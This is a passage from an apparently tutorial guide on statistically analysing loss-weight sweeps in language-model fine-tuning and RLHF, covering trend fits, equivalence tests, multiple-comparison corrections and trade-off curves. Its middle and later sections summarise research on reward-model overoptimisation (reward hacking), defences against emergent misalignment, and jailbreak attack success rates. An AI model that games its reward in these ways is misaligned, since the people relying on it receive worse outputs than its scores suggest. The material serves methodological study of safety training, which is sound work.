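When the results form a peak, or a valley for a rate the team wants to lower, the best weight lies inside the tested range. A smooth U-shape suggests that the range and spacing were about right. A sharp V is harder to interpret because the team may have tested too few weights near the best one. If the harmful-answer rate is 8 per cent at λ = 0.1 and 18 per cent at both 0.03 and 0.3, the team should test 0.05 and 0.2, and run more seeds at 0.1, before it concludes that the rate is sensitive to the weight.

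A cliff is a place where a small change in the weight produces a large change in the result. In the KL sweep by Kaczér and colleagues, most of the medical learning disappeared between weights of 0.03 and 0.3. Patterson and colleagues take a sudden drop outside a narrow range as a sign that the algorithm will be hard to tune on a new problem. A weight just short of a cliff is therefore a risky default, even if it gives the best result in the sweep.

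Noise can also create apparent patterns across settings of λ. With a run-to-run standard deviation of 4 points and three seeds per setting, each mean has a standard error of 2.3 points. Even if λ had no effect, the highest and lowest means among the five positive settings would differ by 5.4 points on average, which is more than the team's smallest difference of interest.

### Fitting a trend

A fitted trend uses the order of the λ values, which separate comparisons between settings ignore. These are invented means for the tax team, each from three seeds:

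| λ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers (%) | 20 | 18.5 | 17.5 | 15 | 13.5 | 12 |

No two neighbouring positive values differ by more than 2.5 points, which is less than the standard error of such a difference (3.3). The team might be tempted to compare λ = 1, the best value, with the rest. But it would be choosing that value because its result was low, and luck probably contributed to the low result. A line through all 15 positive runs avoids the choice. With x = log₁₀ λ and y the harmful-answer rate, the slope and its standard error are

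b = Σ(x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / Σ(x_i − x̄)²

SE(b) = σ / √Σ(x_i − x̄)²

The sum in the second formula is 2.5 with one run at each of the five values of λ and 7.5 with three runs at each, so the standard error with three runs is 4/√7.5, or 1.46 points per tenfold change in λ. Over the hundredfold change from 0.01 to 1, the fitted line falls 6.8 points, with a standard error of 2.9 points.

Comparing only the two ends gives a fall of 6.5 points with a standard error of 3.3. If the team pools its noise estimate over all six settings, the 95 per cent interval for the fall is 6.8 ± 6.4 points using the trend and 6.5 ± 7.1 points using the two ends. Only the trend's interval excludes zero. Both intervals include values above and below 5 points, so the team can't tell from either whether the fall is that large.

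Fitting a trend improves precision only modestly over comparing the two ends. To get a standard error of 2.9 points from the ends alone, the team would need nearly four seeds at each end instead of three. The runs at λ = 0.1 contribute almost nothing to the slope estimate because they lie in the middle of the range. Putting all 15 runs at the two ends would cut the standard error to 2.1 points, but the team would have no data on the shape of the trend between them.

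The trend leaves out λ = 0. To include it and use all the data, the team can compare the average of the three runs at λ = 0 with the average of the 15 runs at positive λ. The difference is 4.7 points with a standard error of 2.5, most of which comes from having only three runs at zero. Three more runs there would reduce the standard error to 1.9.

### When a straight line is the wrong model

A straight line can miss a large effect completely. If the five rates were 18, 13, 10, 13 and 18 per cent, the fitted slope would be almost exactly zero although λ changes the rate by 8 points. The team can check for this by adding a squared term:

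y = a + b·x + c·x²

Here the estimate of c is about three standard errors from zero, so even three seeds per setting are enough to detect the bend. A general test for any departure from the line would miss it, because it spreads its power over every possible shape. The test's F statistic, which compares the means' scatter around the line with the scatter between seeds, is 3.1, just below the 3.5 required for significance.

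A straight line fits a cliff poorly. A line fitted to the medical results of Kaczér and colleagues predicts a fall of 14 points between weights of 0.01 and 0.03, but the measured fall was less than one point. At a weight of 1.0 it predicts −0.7 per cent, which is impossible. An S-shaped curve suits such data better because it can be flat at both ends and stays between 0 and 100 per cent. But it has more parameters to estimate, so a sweep with only one value on the steep part can't locate the cliff precisely.

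A line through the means is also a poor summary when each run either succeeds or fails. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to play text puzzles in which a familiar tool, such as a key, sometimes stops working and the player has to switch to another. They then tested whether reinforcement learning would teach the models to switch under nine different rules. The models learned to switch under none of the rules in 138 of the 210 runs, under all nine in 53, and under only some in 19. The average number of rules learned would therefore describe hardly any of the runs.

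Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues instead modelled the probability that a run succeeds, which they defined as learning more than half of the rules. Their predictor D comes from the model before training. The training algorithm compares groups of attempts at the same puzzle, and D is the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switches tools and wins. The fitted curve is

P(success) = 1 − exp( −exp( −5.75 + 3.47·log₁₀ D ) )

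The probability is about 10 per cent at D = 10, 50 per cent at D = 35 and 90 per cent at D = 80. A team whose runs either work or collapse could fit the same kind of curve using log λ instead of log D.

### Testing for interactions

Saying that a weight needs retuning implies an interaction, meaning that the effect of λ differs between models or recipes. Testing for an interaction requires comparing the effects directly, but researchers often test each model separately and compare which effects are significant. Suppose the harmful-answer rate falls by 6.8 ± 6.4 points over the sweep in one model and by 4.0 ± 6.4 in another. Only the first fall is statistically significant. But the falls differ by 2.8 ± 8.5 points, so the results give no reason to think that the models respond differently.

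A direct test fits two equations to all the runs together, where j stands for the model or recipe:

Shared slope: y = a_j + b·log₁₀ λ

Separate slopes: y = a_j + b_j·log₁₀ λ

Separate slopes always fit at least as well as a shared slope, because they include it as a special case. The test's p-value is the probability that chance alone would improve the fit by at least as much as observed if the true slopes were equal.

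Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues ran such a test on their success curve. They made twelve variants of their recipe, for example by changing the learning rate, optimiser or model size, or by adding a KL penalty, and did 70 runs with the original and with each variant. Giving each recipe its own slope did not significantly improve the fit to the 910 runs (p = 0.46), so one slope, with a different threshold for each recipe, was an adequate summary.

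This doesn't establish that the slopes are equal. When each change was considered separately, the curve was flatter with plain SGD and steeper with the KL penalty. Two exceptions among twelve could be chance. If none of the changes affected the slope and each were tested independently at the 5 per cent level, two or more would look significant about 12 per cent of the time. But a joint test of all twelve changes also has little power to detect a real difference in one of them. A researcher interested in the KL penalty should name that comparison in advance and test it alone.

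The same experiment did contain an interaction, but it affected the threshold, so a test of slopes can't detect it. The KL penalty alone raised the number of successful groups a run needed by about half, and so did dividing each reward signal by the spread within its group. Runs with both changes needed about as many groups as runs with neither, whereas independent effects would have multiplied the requirement by about 2.25.

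That calculation multiplies effects instead of adding them, and whether an interaction exists can depend on the choice of scale. Suppose a penalty cuts harmful answers from 20 to 10 per cent in one model and from 6 to 3 per cent in another. The rate halves in both models, so there is no interaction in ratios, but there is one in percentage points, because the rate falls by 10 points in the first model and 3 in the second. A developer who cares about the number of harmful answers should use percentage points, while one who wants to know whether the penalty works the same way in both models may prefer ratios. Either developer should choose the scale before seeing the results.

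Detecting an interaction also takes more runs. For two models, each with and without the penalty, the difference between the two effects has a standard error of σ·√(4/n), where n is the number of seeds in each of the four cells. When σ is 4, detecting a 5-point interaction with 80 per cent power takes about 20 seeds per cell, or 80 runs. A simple comparison between two settings takes half as many seeds per cell.

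### Showing that a weight makes little difference

A claim that a result is "robust to λ" needs its own evidence, and a non-significant test isn't enough. With three seeds per setting and σ = 4, an ordinary t-test misses a true 5-point effect about four times in five, so a small experiment will usually show "no significant difference" whether or not the weight matters.

Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test assumes that the true difference is at least as large as the smallest difference of interest, here 5 points, and looks for evidence against that assumption. The usual version uses two one-sided tests at the 5 per cent level, one for whether the true difference is above −5 points and the other for whether it is below +5. Both tests pass if and only if the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5. The interval is 90 per cent instead of 95 because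 each end leaves out 5 per cent.

With three seeds per setting, the multiplier for a 90 per cent interval is 2.13, which makes the interval about ±7 points. The test would fail even if the two means were identical, unless the team's six runs happened to vary much less than usual. Pooling the noise estimate over all six settings narrows the interval to ±5.8 points, which is still too wide.

The number of seeds needed follows from the same reasoning as the earlier power formula. If the true difference is zero, M is the margin and the team wants an 80 per cent chance of passing, it can afford a 10 per cent chance of failing on each side:

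n = 2·(1.645 + 1.282)²·σ²/M² ≈ 17.1·σ²/M²

For σ = 4 and M = 5, this gives 11 seeds per setting, or 12 with the t-distribution. If the true difference is 2 points, still well within the margin, the formula gives 22.

An experiment can therefore end in several ways:

| 95% interval for the difference | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| −12 to −4 | −11.3 to −4.7 | There is a difference, perhaps a large one |
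| −3 to 3 | −2.5 to 2.5 | Any difference is smaller than 5 points |
| −4 to −1 | −3.7 to −1.3 | There is a difference, but it is smaller than 5 points |
| −9 to 5 | −7.8 to 3.8 | Unresolved |

Robustness over a range is harder to establish than equivalence between two settings. The five positive values of λ form ten pairs, and all ten must pass the equivalence test. With 12 seeds per value, the chance of that is little more than a third even if λ has no effect. Raising it to 80 per cent takes about 19 seeds per value, or 95 runs. Estimating a trend needs fewer runs, since three seeds per value are enough to narrow the 90 per cent interval for the change over the two decades of λ to ±5.2 points. But a small slope supports robustness only if the relation is roughly a straight line, because a curve with a deep dip in the middle can have an overall slope of zero.

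Most teams can't do 95 fine-tuning runs, but they can still report the interval and say what it rules out. "Changing λ from 0.01 to 1 altered the rate by less than 9 points" is less impressive than "robust", but a reader can use it. Patterson and colleagues similarly advise researchers with less computing power to ask a different question. They consider insensitivity hard to show convincingly because it requires testing a wide range with many intermediate values, and possibly several test problems.

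### Three published robustness claims

Published claims of robustness often apply to one outcome but not another. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on mathematical text, which included three sets of worked solutions in recognisably different formats, two in code and one in prose. They then trained models with 150 million parameters by reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems, using KL coefficients of 0, 0.001 and 0.01.

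Coefficients of 0 and 0.001 gave similar results for every mixture of training text tested. With both, the models soon wrote nearly all their solutions in one format, usually the simpler style of code. At 0.01, the models still wrote some solutions in ordinary prose when the training text included that format. Single-attempt accuracy ended up about the same as at 0.001. The share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts held steady at 0.01 but fell slightly towards the end of training at 0.001.

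A paper that reported only single-attempt accuracy could call the method robust to KL coefficients from 0 to 0.01, even though the coefficient affected the variety of solutions. Agreement across several mixtures is better evidence than one pair of runs, but the three values tested cover only a tenfold range of positive coefficients. The result also depended on the algorithm. With GRPO, a coefficient of 0.01 did not preserve the other formats. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because their GRPO runs put the penalty in the loss, while their PPO runs put it in the reward.

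The second claim is that a method works over a middle range of weights and fails on either side. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to play Crafter, a Minecraft-like survival game, and to decide when to write down a plan. They tested KL coefficients of 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.3, and described the method as robust from 0.1 to 0.2. At 0.05, the model tended to plan only once, at the start of the game. At 0.3, it kept attempting invalid actions, apparently because the KL penalty held it too close to the reference model.

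The plateau spans only a factor of two, and the whole sweep a factor of six. On a logarithmic axis, the the method works only in a narrow range and fails on either side, so I would call it sensitive to this coefficient. The sweep is informative because Paglieri and colleagues tracked planning and invalid actions as well as the score, so they could see that the two ends failed for different reasons.

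To test stability, they also left out the usual warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually at the start. Their settings for the reinforcement-learning runs list a KL coefficient of 0.05, the value that failed in the sweep. Warm-up may therefore widen the range of coefficients that work. If so, the weight interacts with a hyperparameter that the sweep held fixed. Running 0.05 and 0.1 with and without warm-up would test this.

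In another experiment, Paglieri and colleagues penalised the model by 0, 0.001 or 0.005 points for each token of a plan. The penalty made plans shorter and rarer but hardly affected the game score. They suggest that the trained model no longer needed to write its plans out. The weight on InstructGPT's pretraining term similarly affected one outcome but had little effect on another.

The third claim comes from research on jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, split each response into its reasoning and its final answer and gave more weight in the DPO loss to whichever part was more harmful. They tested four values of a scaling factor α on a 3-billion-parameter model and concluded that the method is robust to it. For comparison, they also varied the learning rate:

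| α | Successful attacks (%) | Learning rate | Successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.69 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.58 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.58 |
| | | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.93 |

The learning-rate sweep makes the claim about α more credible, because it shows that a hyperparameter can change the outcome. Average accuracy on a general knowledge test also stayed between 48.1 and 49.4 per cent for all four values of α. Over this tenfold range, α evidently matters much less than the learning rate.

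However, attacks succeed only about 0.6 per cent of the time, so no value of α can improve the rate by more than 0.6 points, and a 5-point margin would be meaningless. A more useful comparison is with the benefit of the method itself. On this model, 1.04 per cent of attacks succeeded with ordinary DPO and 0.58 per cent with the weighted version, a gain of 0.46 points. Success rates across the four values of α differ by up to 0.12 points, about a quarter of that gain.

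Hu and colleagues print a ± figure beside most results, such as 0.58 ± 0.83. It seems to describe the spread across types of attack, since the undisguised requests, which come in only one form, have no such figure. It therefore doesn't measure how much the result would change with a new seed. The sweep also has no run at α = 0, so it can't show whether the factor is needed. It used the best learning rate, 10⁻⁶, at which attacks almost never succeed. α could make a larger difference at 5 × 10⁻⁷, where 1.85 per cent of attacks succeeded.

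### Correcting for several comparisons

A sweep gives a team many chances to find an apparent effect by luck. If λ has no effect and the tax team compares each of the five positive values with zero at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false finding is up to 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 per cent. The chance is somewhat lower in practice because the five comparisons share the same runs at λ = 0. Testing three outcomes at each value makes 15 comparisons and raises the limit to 54 per cent.

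Holm's method, named after the statistician Sture Holm, keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5 per cent. The team sorts its m p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m−1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. That comparison and all the later ones count as unresolved. Here is an invented example:

| Comparison with λ = 0 | p-value | Holm threshold | Result |
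|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 0.004 | 0.0100 | Significant |
| λ = 0.3 | 0.011 | 0.0125 | Significant |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.0167 | Unresolved |
| λ = 0.03 | 0.030 | 0.0250 | Unresolved |
| λ = 0.01 | 0.400 | 0.0500 | Unresolved |

Without a correction, the team would have claimed four effects. The simpler Bonferroni correction, which uses 0.05/m for every comparison, would have left only the first.

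Holm's method keeps the chance of any false positive across m comparisons to at most 0.05. Suppose λ has no effect in k of them. When the method first wrongly marks one of these k as significant, it can have marked at most m − k others, so the threshold is no higher than 0.05/k. A false positive therefore requires at least one of the k p-values to fall below 0.05/k, and the chance of that is at most k × 0.05/k = 0.05. The argument doesn't assume the comparisons are independent, so it covers a sweep in which they share a baseline.

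Correcting for multiple comparisons makes each one less sensitive, so the team benefits from planning fewer of them. A single trend test over the positive values needs no correction if the team named it in advance as its main test. The need for correction also depends on the claim. The team originally claimed that the penalty works at *some* λ between 0.01 and 1, which calls for a correction because it gives the team five chances to succeed. To claim robustness, the team has to show that *all* the values are equivalent. It can test each pair at the full 5 per cent level because every pair must pass.

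## Sweeps with two outcomes: moving along a trade-off or improving it

A loss weight can clearly improve one outcome while making another worse. Suppose the tax team finds, with enough seeds to rule out chance, that the harmful-answer rate falls from 20 per cent at λ = 0 to 12 per cent at λ = 1. Some fall was almost guaranteed, because the penalty pulls the model back towards the original model, which is less harmful. The team still needs to know how much task accuracy it lost, and whether it could have achieved the same 8-point reduction while losing less.

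A trade-off curve shows the best achievable combinations of two outcomes. A setting lies on the curve if no other setting does at least as well on both outcomes and better on one. These invented results show how a weight can move a model along the curve without shifting the curve itself:

| Run | Harmful answers (%) | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, full run | 20 | 80 |
| λ = 0.1, full run | 15 | 70 |
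| λ = 1, full run | 12 | 64 |
| No penalty, stopped after two thirds of the run | 15 | 70 |
| No penalty, stopped halfway | 12 | 64 |
| Safety examples added, no penalty | 12 | 79 |

The first five rows lie on one curve, and changing λ only moves the result along it. The team could have reached the λ = 1 result by training for half as long, without running a reference model. The safety examples shift the curve, because they leave accuracy 15 points higher than λ = 1 does at the same rate of harmful answers.

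### The KL penalty as early stopping

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) tested whether the KL penalty in RLHF does more than select a point on the curve. Measuring true quality at many points in training would have taken a very large number of human ratings, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, taken from the InstructGPT work, in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on 90 per cent of those labels. They then used PPO to train a language model to raise the proxy's score, and tracked the gold score separately.

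Without a penalty, the gold score first rose and then fell as training continued, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, this formula fitted the gold score well:

R(d) = d·(a − b·log d)

Here a and b are constants estimated from the runs. Setting the derivative, a − b − b·log d, to zero puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1). The predicted score falls back to zero, the starting model's score, at d = e^(a/b), where the KL is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. A KL penalty could help by changing a or b so that the gold score is higher at the same distance, or it could leave both constants unchanged and limit how large d becomes.

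Gao and colleagues found that changing the weight of the KL penalty moved the model along a trade-off without improving it. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model against a proxy reward model of the same size at several penalty weights, and the gold score depended only on the KL the model had reached. With larger weights, the KL levelled off during training, so the gold score settled earlier. Stopping an unpenalised run at the same KL would have given about the same gold score.

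At a given KL, penalised runs had higher proxy scores than unpenalised ones but no measurable gain in gold score, so Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments. A researcher without the gold model would have concluded that the penalty improved the trade-off.

They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's default settings. PPO also limits how far each update moves the model from its own recent version, so the KL grows more slowly even without an explicit penalty. Human raters may differ from a proxy in ways that a gold model with the proxy's architecture doesn't. The gold score is a single number, so it may leave out something that a penalty protects. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments on mathematical text, for example, a KL weight preserved the variety of a model's solutions but hardly changed single-attempt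 accuracy.

The KL on the horizontal axis is only a stand-in for the harms people care about, and a poor one for comparing different methods. Gao and colleagues also tried best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL from the starting model is log n − (n−1)/n, or only 5.9 for n = 1,000. Reinforcement learning took far more KL than best-of-n both to raise the gold score and to lower it. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation across methods, so a comparison at equal KL is safer between two weights of one method than between two methods.

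### New methods against a KL baseline

Later studies have used the same gold-model design to ask whether a new method beats the KL penalty. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed SignCert-PO, which gives less influence to answers whose scores are fragile. Like GRPO, it compares each answer's reward with its group's average. If the difference A is positive, training makes the answer more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. The method calculates how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to reverse the sign of A:

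Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

where h is the list of features that the last layer receives for the answer and h̄ is the group's average. It then multiplies A by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets the strength of the correction. With ε = 0.1, an answer with Δ = 0.3 keeps two thirds of its influence, while one with Δ = 0.05 gets a factor of −1, which reverses the update.

In a Reddit summarisation task with Pythia 1B, the gold model rated SignCert-PO's summaries above human-written ones 60.0 per cent of the time. The baseline, a variant of GRPO with a KL weight of 0.01, scored 21.0 per cent (both averaged over three seeds). These scores are from the end of training, after the baseline's gold reward had collapsed, so they exaggerate SignCert-PO's advantage over a baseline stopped before the collapse.

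Ono and colleagues also made the fairer comparison, which uses the baseline's peak gold reward. The baseline reached that peak at a KL of about 100, and SignCert-PO finished with a higher gold reward at a much smaller KL. This is evidence that the curve shifted, since no stopping point on the baseline run would have matched SignCert-PO.

Their sweep of the KL weight gives weaker support. They ran both methods at 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01. The gold reward collapsed with both methods at 0.001, and SignCert-PO did better at the two larger weights. The sweep stops at 0.01, so it doesn't show whether a larger weight would have prevented the baseline's decline. If the penalty only acts as early stopping, a larger weight would at best have kept the baseline's gold reward at its peak. The shift also doesn't appear in every model. With Qwen2.5 1.5B, SignCert-PO won 66.0 per cent of comparisons and the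 baseline won 66.9 per cent.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result from the KL penalty on the same task. With a tuned weight, Pythia 1B won 62.2 per cent of comparisons judged by the same gold model. The two studies trained their proxy reward models differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a KL penalty can clearly do better than 21.0 per cent.

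Ackermann and colleagues were testing reference resets, which replace the reference model with the current model at regular intervals during training. In theory a reset only weakens the penalty. Rearranging the formula behind DPO gives the best policy under a KL weight of β:

log π = log π_ref + r/β + a constant for each prompt

If this policy becomes the new reference and training again reaches the optimum, the reward term becomes 2r/β. After i such rounds it is i·r/β, the same as after a single round with a weight of β/i. If training always reached the optimum, resets would therefore produce the same models as a smaller β, so a sweep of β is the right control.

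For Pythia 1B, Ackermann and colleagues plotted the gold score against the KL from the initial model, and no value of β matched the resets. Resets won 78.1 per cent of comparisons, against 62.2 for the tuned penalty. The advantage was also large for Pythia 2.8B (76.4 against 68.5) and Qwen2.5 0.5B (70.2 against 54.1), but there was none for Qwen2.5 1.5B (82.0 against 82.5). They ask whether a scheduled or weaker β would do as well, and their Pythia 1B plot shows that weaker constant values did not. A closer control would divide β by 2, 3 and so on at the steps where the resets occur and keep the original reference model.

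For Pythia 1B, then, resets shift the curve of gold score against KL. They also need many more gradient steps, so a developer with a fixed computing budget may face a different curve. Partly for this reason, Ackermann and colleagues also tried gradient regularisation, which penalises the squared norm of the gradient directly. They argue that errors in a reward model often appear as narrow peaks, and that keeping the gradient small steers training towards broader ones. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, they tuned the strength of each method by grid search and stopped every run early according to its win rate in training:

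| Win rate (%) | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

The first two rows bear on the early-stopping result of 2022. If a KL penalty did nothing beyond early stopping, an unpenalised run that stops early should score about as well, but here it scored 4 to 9 points lower. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the penalty was tuned by grid search and the unpenalised run wasn't. A stopping rule based on training win rates may also miss the best checkpoint. Still, the gap is a reason for a team not to assume that early stopping can replace the penalty in its own setting.

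The last row shows a gain on a single outcome. In a separate experiment on school mathematics, gradient regularisation raised a 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 52.1 to 56.2 per cent, but the model followed the required answer format slightly less well. The change may therefore be a move along the trade-off between accuracy and format rather than an improvement in it.

### Three outcomes in the defences against emergent misalignment

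Adding a third outcome can change which method seems to offer the best trade-off. In their study of emergent misalignment, Kaczér and colleagues had a judge model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and as incoherent if it scored below 50 for coherence. They wanted few misaligned or incoherent answers to general questions. They also wanted the model to learn its narrow training task, even though that task was to give bad advice, because a defence that blocks this learning could also block harmless customisation.

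Besides the KL penalty and added safety examples, they tested persona vectors. A persona vector is the average difference between a model's internal activations when it is prompted to be evil and when it is prompted to be helpful. They added α times this vector to the activations during training and removed it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the evil trait, training needs to build less of it into the model's parameters.

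They set α to 1, 1.5, 2, 3 and 5, and swept the KL weight and the share of added examples over the values given earlier. These are some of the results for the 7-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice, with one run per setting:

| Defence | General misalignment (%) | Medical misalignment, the learned task (%) | General incoherence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.75 | 51.73 | 11.21 |
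| KL, λ = 0.03 | 10.25 | 52.53 | 2.88 |
| KL, λ = 0.1 | 1.58 | 35.77 | 0.54 |
| Persona vector, α = 1.5 | 1.46 | 49.53 | 1.12 |
| Persona vector, α = 5 | 0.17 | 29.67 | 1.88 |
| Random examples, 5% | 4.42 | 52.00 | 13.33 |
| Random examples, 50% | 0.52 | 50.80 | 29.57 |
| Selected examples, 5% | 1.48 | 52.35 | 10.62 |
| Selected examples, 50% | 0.08 | 51.10 | 12.07 |

Using 50 per cent random examples gives excellent results on the first two outcomes but makes almost a third of the model's general answers incoherent. Selecting the examples avoids most of this incoherence. The persona vector at α = 1.5 matches 5 per cent selected examples on general misalignment, with about 3 points less medical learning and 9.5 points less incoherence. Neither setting is better on every outcome, so the choice depends on how much each outcome matters to the developer.

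Incoherence can also distort the misalignment rate, because an incoherent answer can't count as misaligned. On the insecure-code data, a persona vector with α = 1 cut general misalignment from 4.01 to 0.72 per cent while incoherence rose from 19 to 55 per cent. Among coherent answers alone, the misaligned share fell from about 4.9 to 1.6 per cent, a reduction of about two thirds, compared with about four fifths across all answers.

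The ranking also depends on the dataset. On medical advice, the persona vector clearly beats the KL penalty. On legal advice, α = 2 gives 3.38 per cent general misalignment and 8.93 per cent on the learned task, while a KL weight of 0.1 gives 2.96 and 9.20. These results are practically the same, but the KL run had far fewer incoherent answers (1.79 per cent against 8.79). Kaczér and colleagues also report 2.21 per cent general misalignment, instead of 2.96, for what appears to be the same KL setting, so differences of less than a percentage point are hard to interpret.

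They describe the methods as "highly sensitive to their hyperparameters", meaning that changing a method's strength usually improves one outcome and worsens another, so the best value depends on the developer's goal. This kind of sensitivity differs from the sharp peak or cliff that makes a weight hard to tune. Two defences don't fit the description. The LDIFS weight had almost no effect at any value, and adding more selected examples kept reducing general misalignment with little harm to the other outcomes.

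For their main comparison, Kaczér and colleagues used one strength for each method. They chose a KL weight of 0.1 because it cut general misalignment by more than 90 per cent and left some narrow learning. For persona vectors, they chose α = 5, the largest value tested, because it gave the strongest and most consistent reduction. A reader who saw only the result for α = 5 would conclude that persona vectors prevent much of the medical learning, although α = 1.5 preserved nearly all of it.

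The effect of a given weight on accuracy also varies with the task. The same study trained models on an invented arithmetic in which the operators swap meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38 per cent accuracy on the three swapped versions. With a KL weight of 0.1, accuracy was 0, 1 and 0 per cent, the same as before training. On the Faroese questions, a model trained with the KL penalty scored slightly higher than one trained without it. A developer therefore can't use a trade-off curve from one task to predict how the penalty will affect accuracy on another.

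### Comparing two curves

A fair comparison starts with a sweep of the baseline's weight, since a new method can easily beat one badly chosen setting. The sweep needs more values where the baseline's results change quickly. In the medical results above, a KL weight of 0.03 preserves the narrow learning and 0.1 nearly eliminates general misalignment, but there is no run between them. If both outcomes fall steadily as λ rises, an intermediate weight could at best combine 1.58 per cent general misalignment with 52.53 per cent medical learning, which would match the selected examples on both outcomes. A run at 0.05 would show how close the baseline can get.

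The same reasoning supports a firmer conclusion on the legal data. A KL weight between the same two values could at best give 2.96 per cent general misalignment and 19.57 per cent on the learned task. Using five per cent selected examples gave 0.79 and 21.73 per cent, which is better on both, so no KL weight in that range could match it. However, incoherence was higher with the selected examples.

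The next step is to compare the methods on one outcome while holding the other fixed. In the tax team's table, the run with safety examples has an accuracy of 79 per cent. A straight line between the two nearest baseline points gives about 19.5 per cent harmful answers at that accuracy, so the safety examples lower the rate by 7.5 percentage points. Methods also differ in computing time, which counts against those that need more of it.

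Both outcomes vary between seeds, so each point needs an error bar in both directions. The two errors are usually related, because a run that happens to learn more tax may also drift further from the original model and give more harmful answers. To allow for this, the team can calculate an adjusted rate for each run:

D = h − m·a

where h is the harmful-answer rate, a is task accuracy and m is the slope of the baseline's curve, here 0.5. All five points on the invented baseline curve have D = −20, and the run with safety examples has D = −27.5. The variance of D between runs is

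σ_h² + m²·σ_a² − 2·m·ρ·σ_h·σ_a

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes across seeds. If both standard deviations are 4 points and ρ is 0.8, D has a standard deviation of 2.7 points. If the outcomes were unrelated, it would be 4.5. Noise that moves runs along the curve does little harm to the comparison, so the team may need fewer seeds than two separate error bars suggest. It should still rerun the best-looking settings with new seeds, because the outer edge of a cloud of noisy points consists partly of lucky runs, and a method with a larger tuning budget has more chances to produce them.

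Finally, the team checks whether early stopping or a lower learning rate reaches the same points. It can start with checkpoints from the unpenalised runs, which takes little extra compute. But if the learning rate decays over training, it is still high at the midpoint, so a run planned to be half as long might do better than a checkpoint taken there. The team should therefore repeat the most promising stopping point as a complete short run. To claim that the short run matches the penalty, the team needs an equivalence test on D.

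Kaczér and colleagues used only one learning rate and one pass through the data in their fine-tuning sweeps, so their results don't show how the KL penalty compares with training less.

### Points that a weighted sum can't reach

Even a perfect sweep of λ can leave out part of the trade-off curve. Suppose training could produce three models with these losses, where lower is better:

| Model | Task loss | Safety loss |
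|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 |
| B | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| C | 5 | 1 |

All three lie on the trade-off curve, since none is worse than another on both losses. But training on task loss + λ × safety loss will never produce B. B has a lower sum than A only if 3.5 + 3.5λ is less than 1 + 5λ, which requires λ above 1.67. It has a lower sum than C only if λ is below 0.6. No value satisfies both conditions, so the result jumps from A to C as λ passes 1.

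No λ selects B because B lies in a dent in the curve. The point halfway between A and C has a loss of 3 on both measures, which is better than B on both. Its weighted sum is the average of the sums for A and C, so for any λ, at least one of A and C has a sum no higher than the midpoint's, and therefore lower than B's. If B's losses were both 2.5, the curve would bulge the other way, and any λ between 0.6 and 1.67 would select B.

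When a sweep crosses a dent in the trade-off curve, the results jump between two very different outcomes, with nothing in between. The team can test more closely spaced values of λ around the jump. If the new results fill the gap, the curve was just steep there. If they still cluster on either side of the gap, a dent is a likely explanation, although unstable training near that weight could produce the same pattern.

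To reach B, the team can replace the weight with a limit, minimising the task loss among models with a safety loss of at most 4. This limit excludes A, and B has a lower task loss than C. Minimising the larger of the two losses would also select B, and weighting the losses before taking the larger would let the team reach other points on the curve.

In practice, the argument is only a guide to what a sweep may miss. It assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the weighted sum, but real runs stop short of it and may end inside a dent. It also applies only to the losses, not to separate measurements such as harmful-answer rates and task accuracy, whose curve can have a dent where the curve of the losses has none.

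## Selective reporting and unequal tuning

After a sweep, a team usually reports its best-scoring setting in the abstract and uses it in later work. That setting may have scored well partly by chance, so the reported result tends to overstate how well the setting works. The problem gets worse if the team tries more settings for its own method than for the baseline.

### How choosing the best result creates an effect

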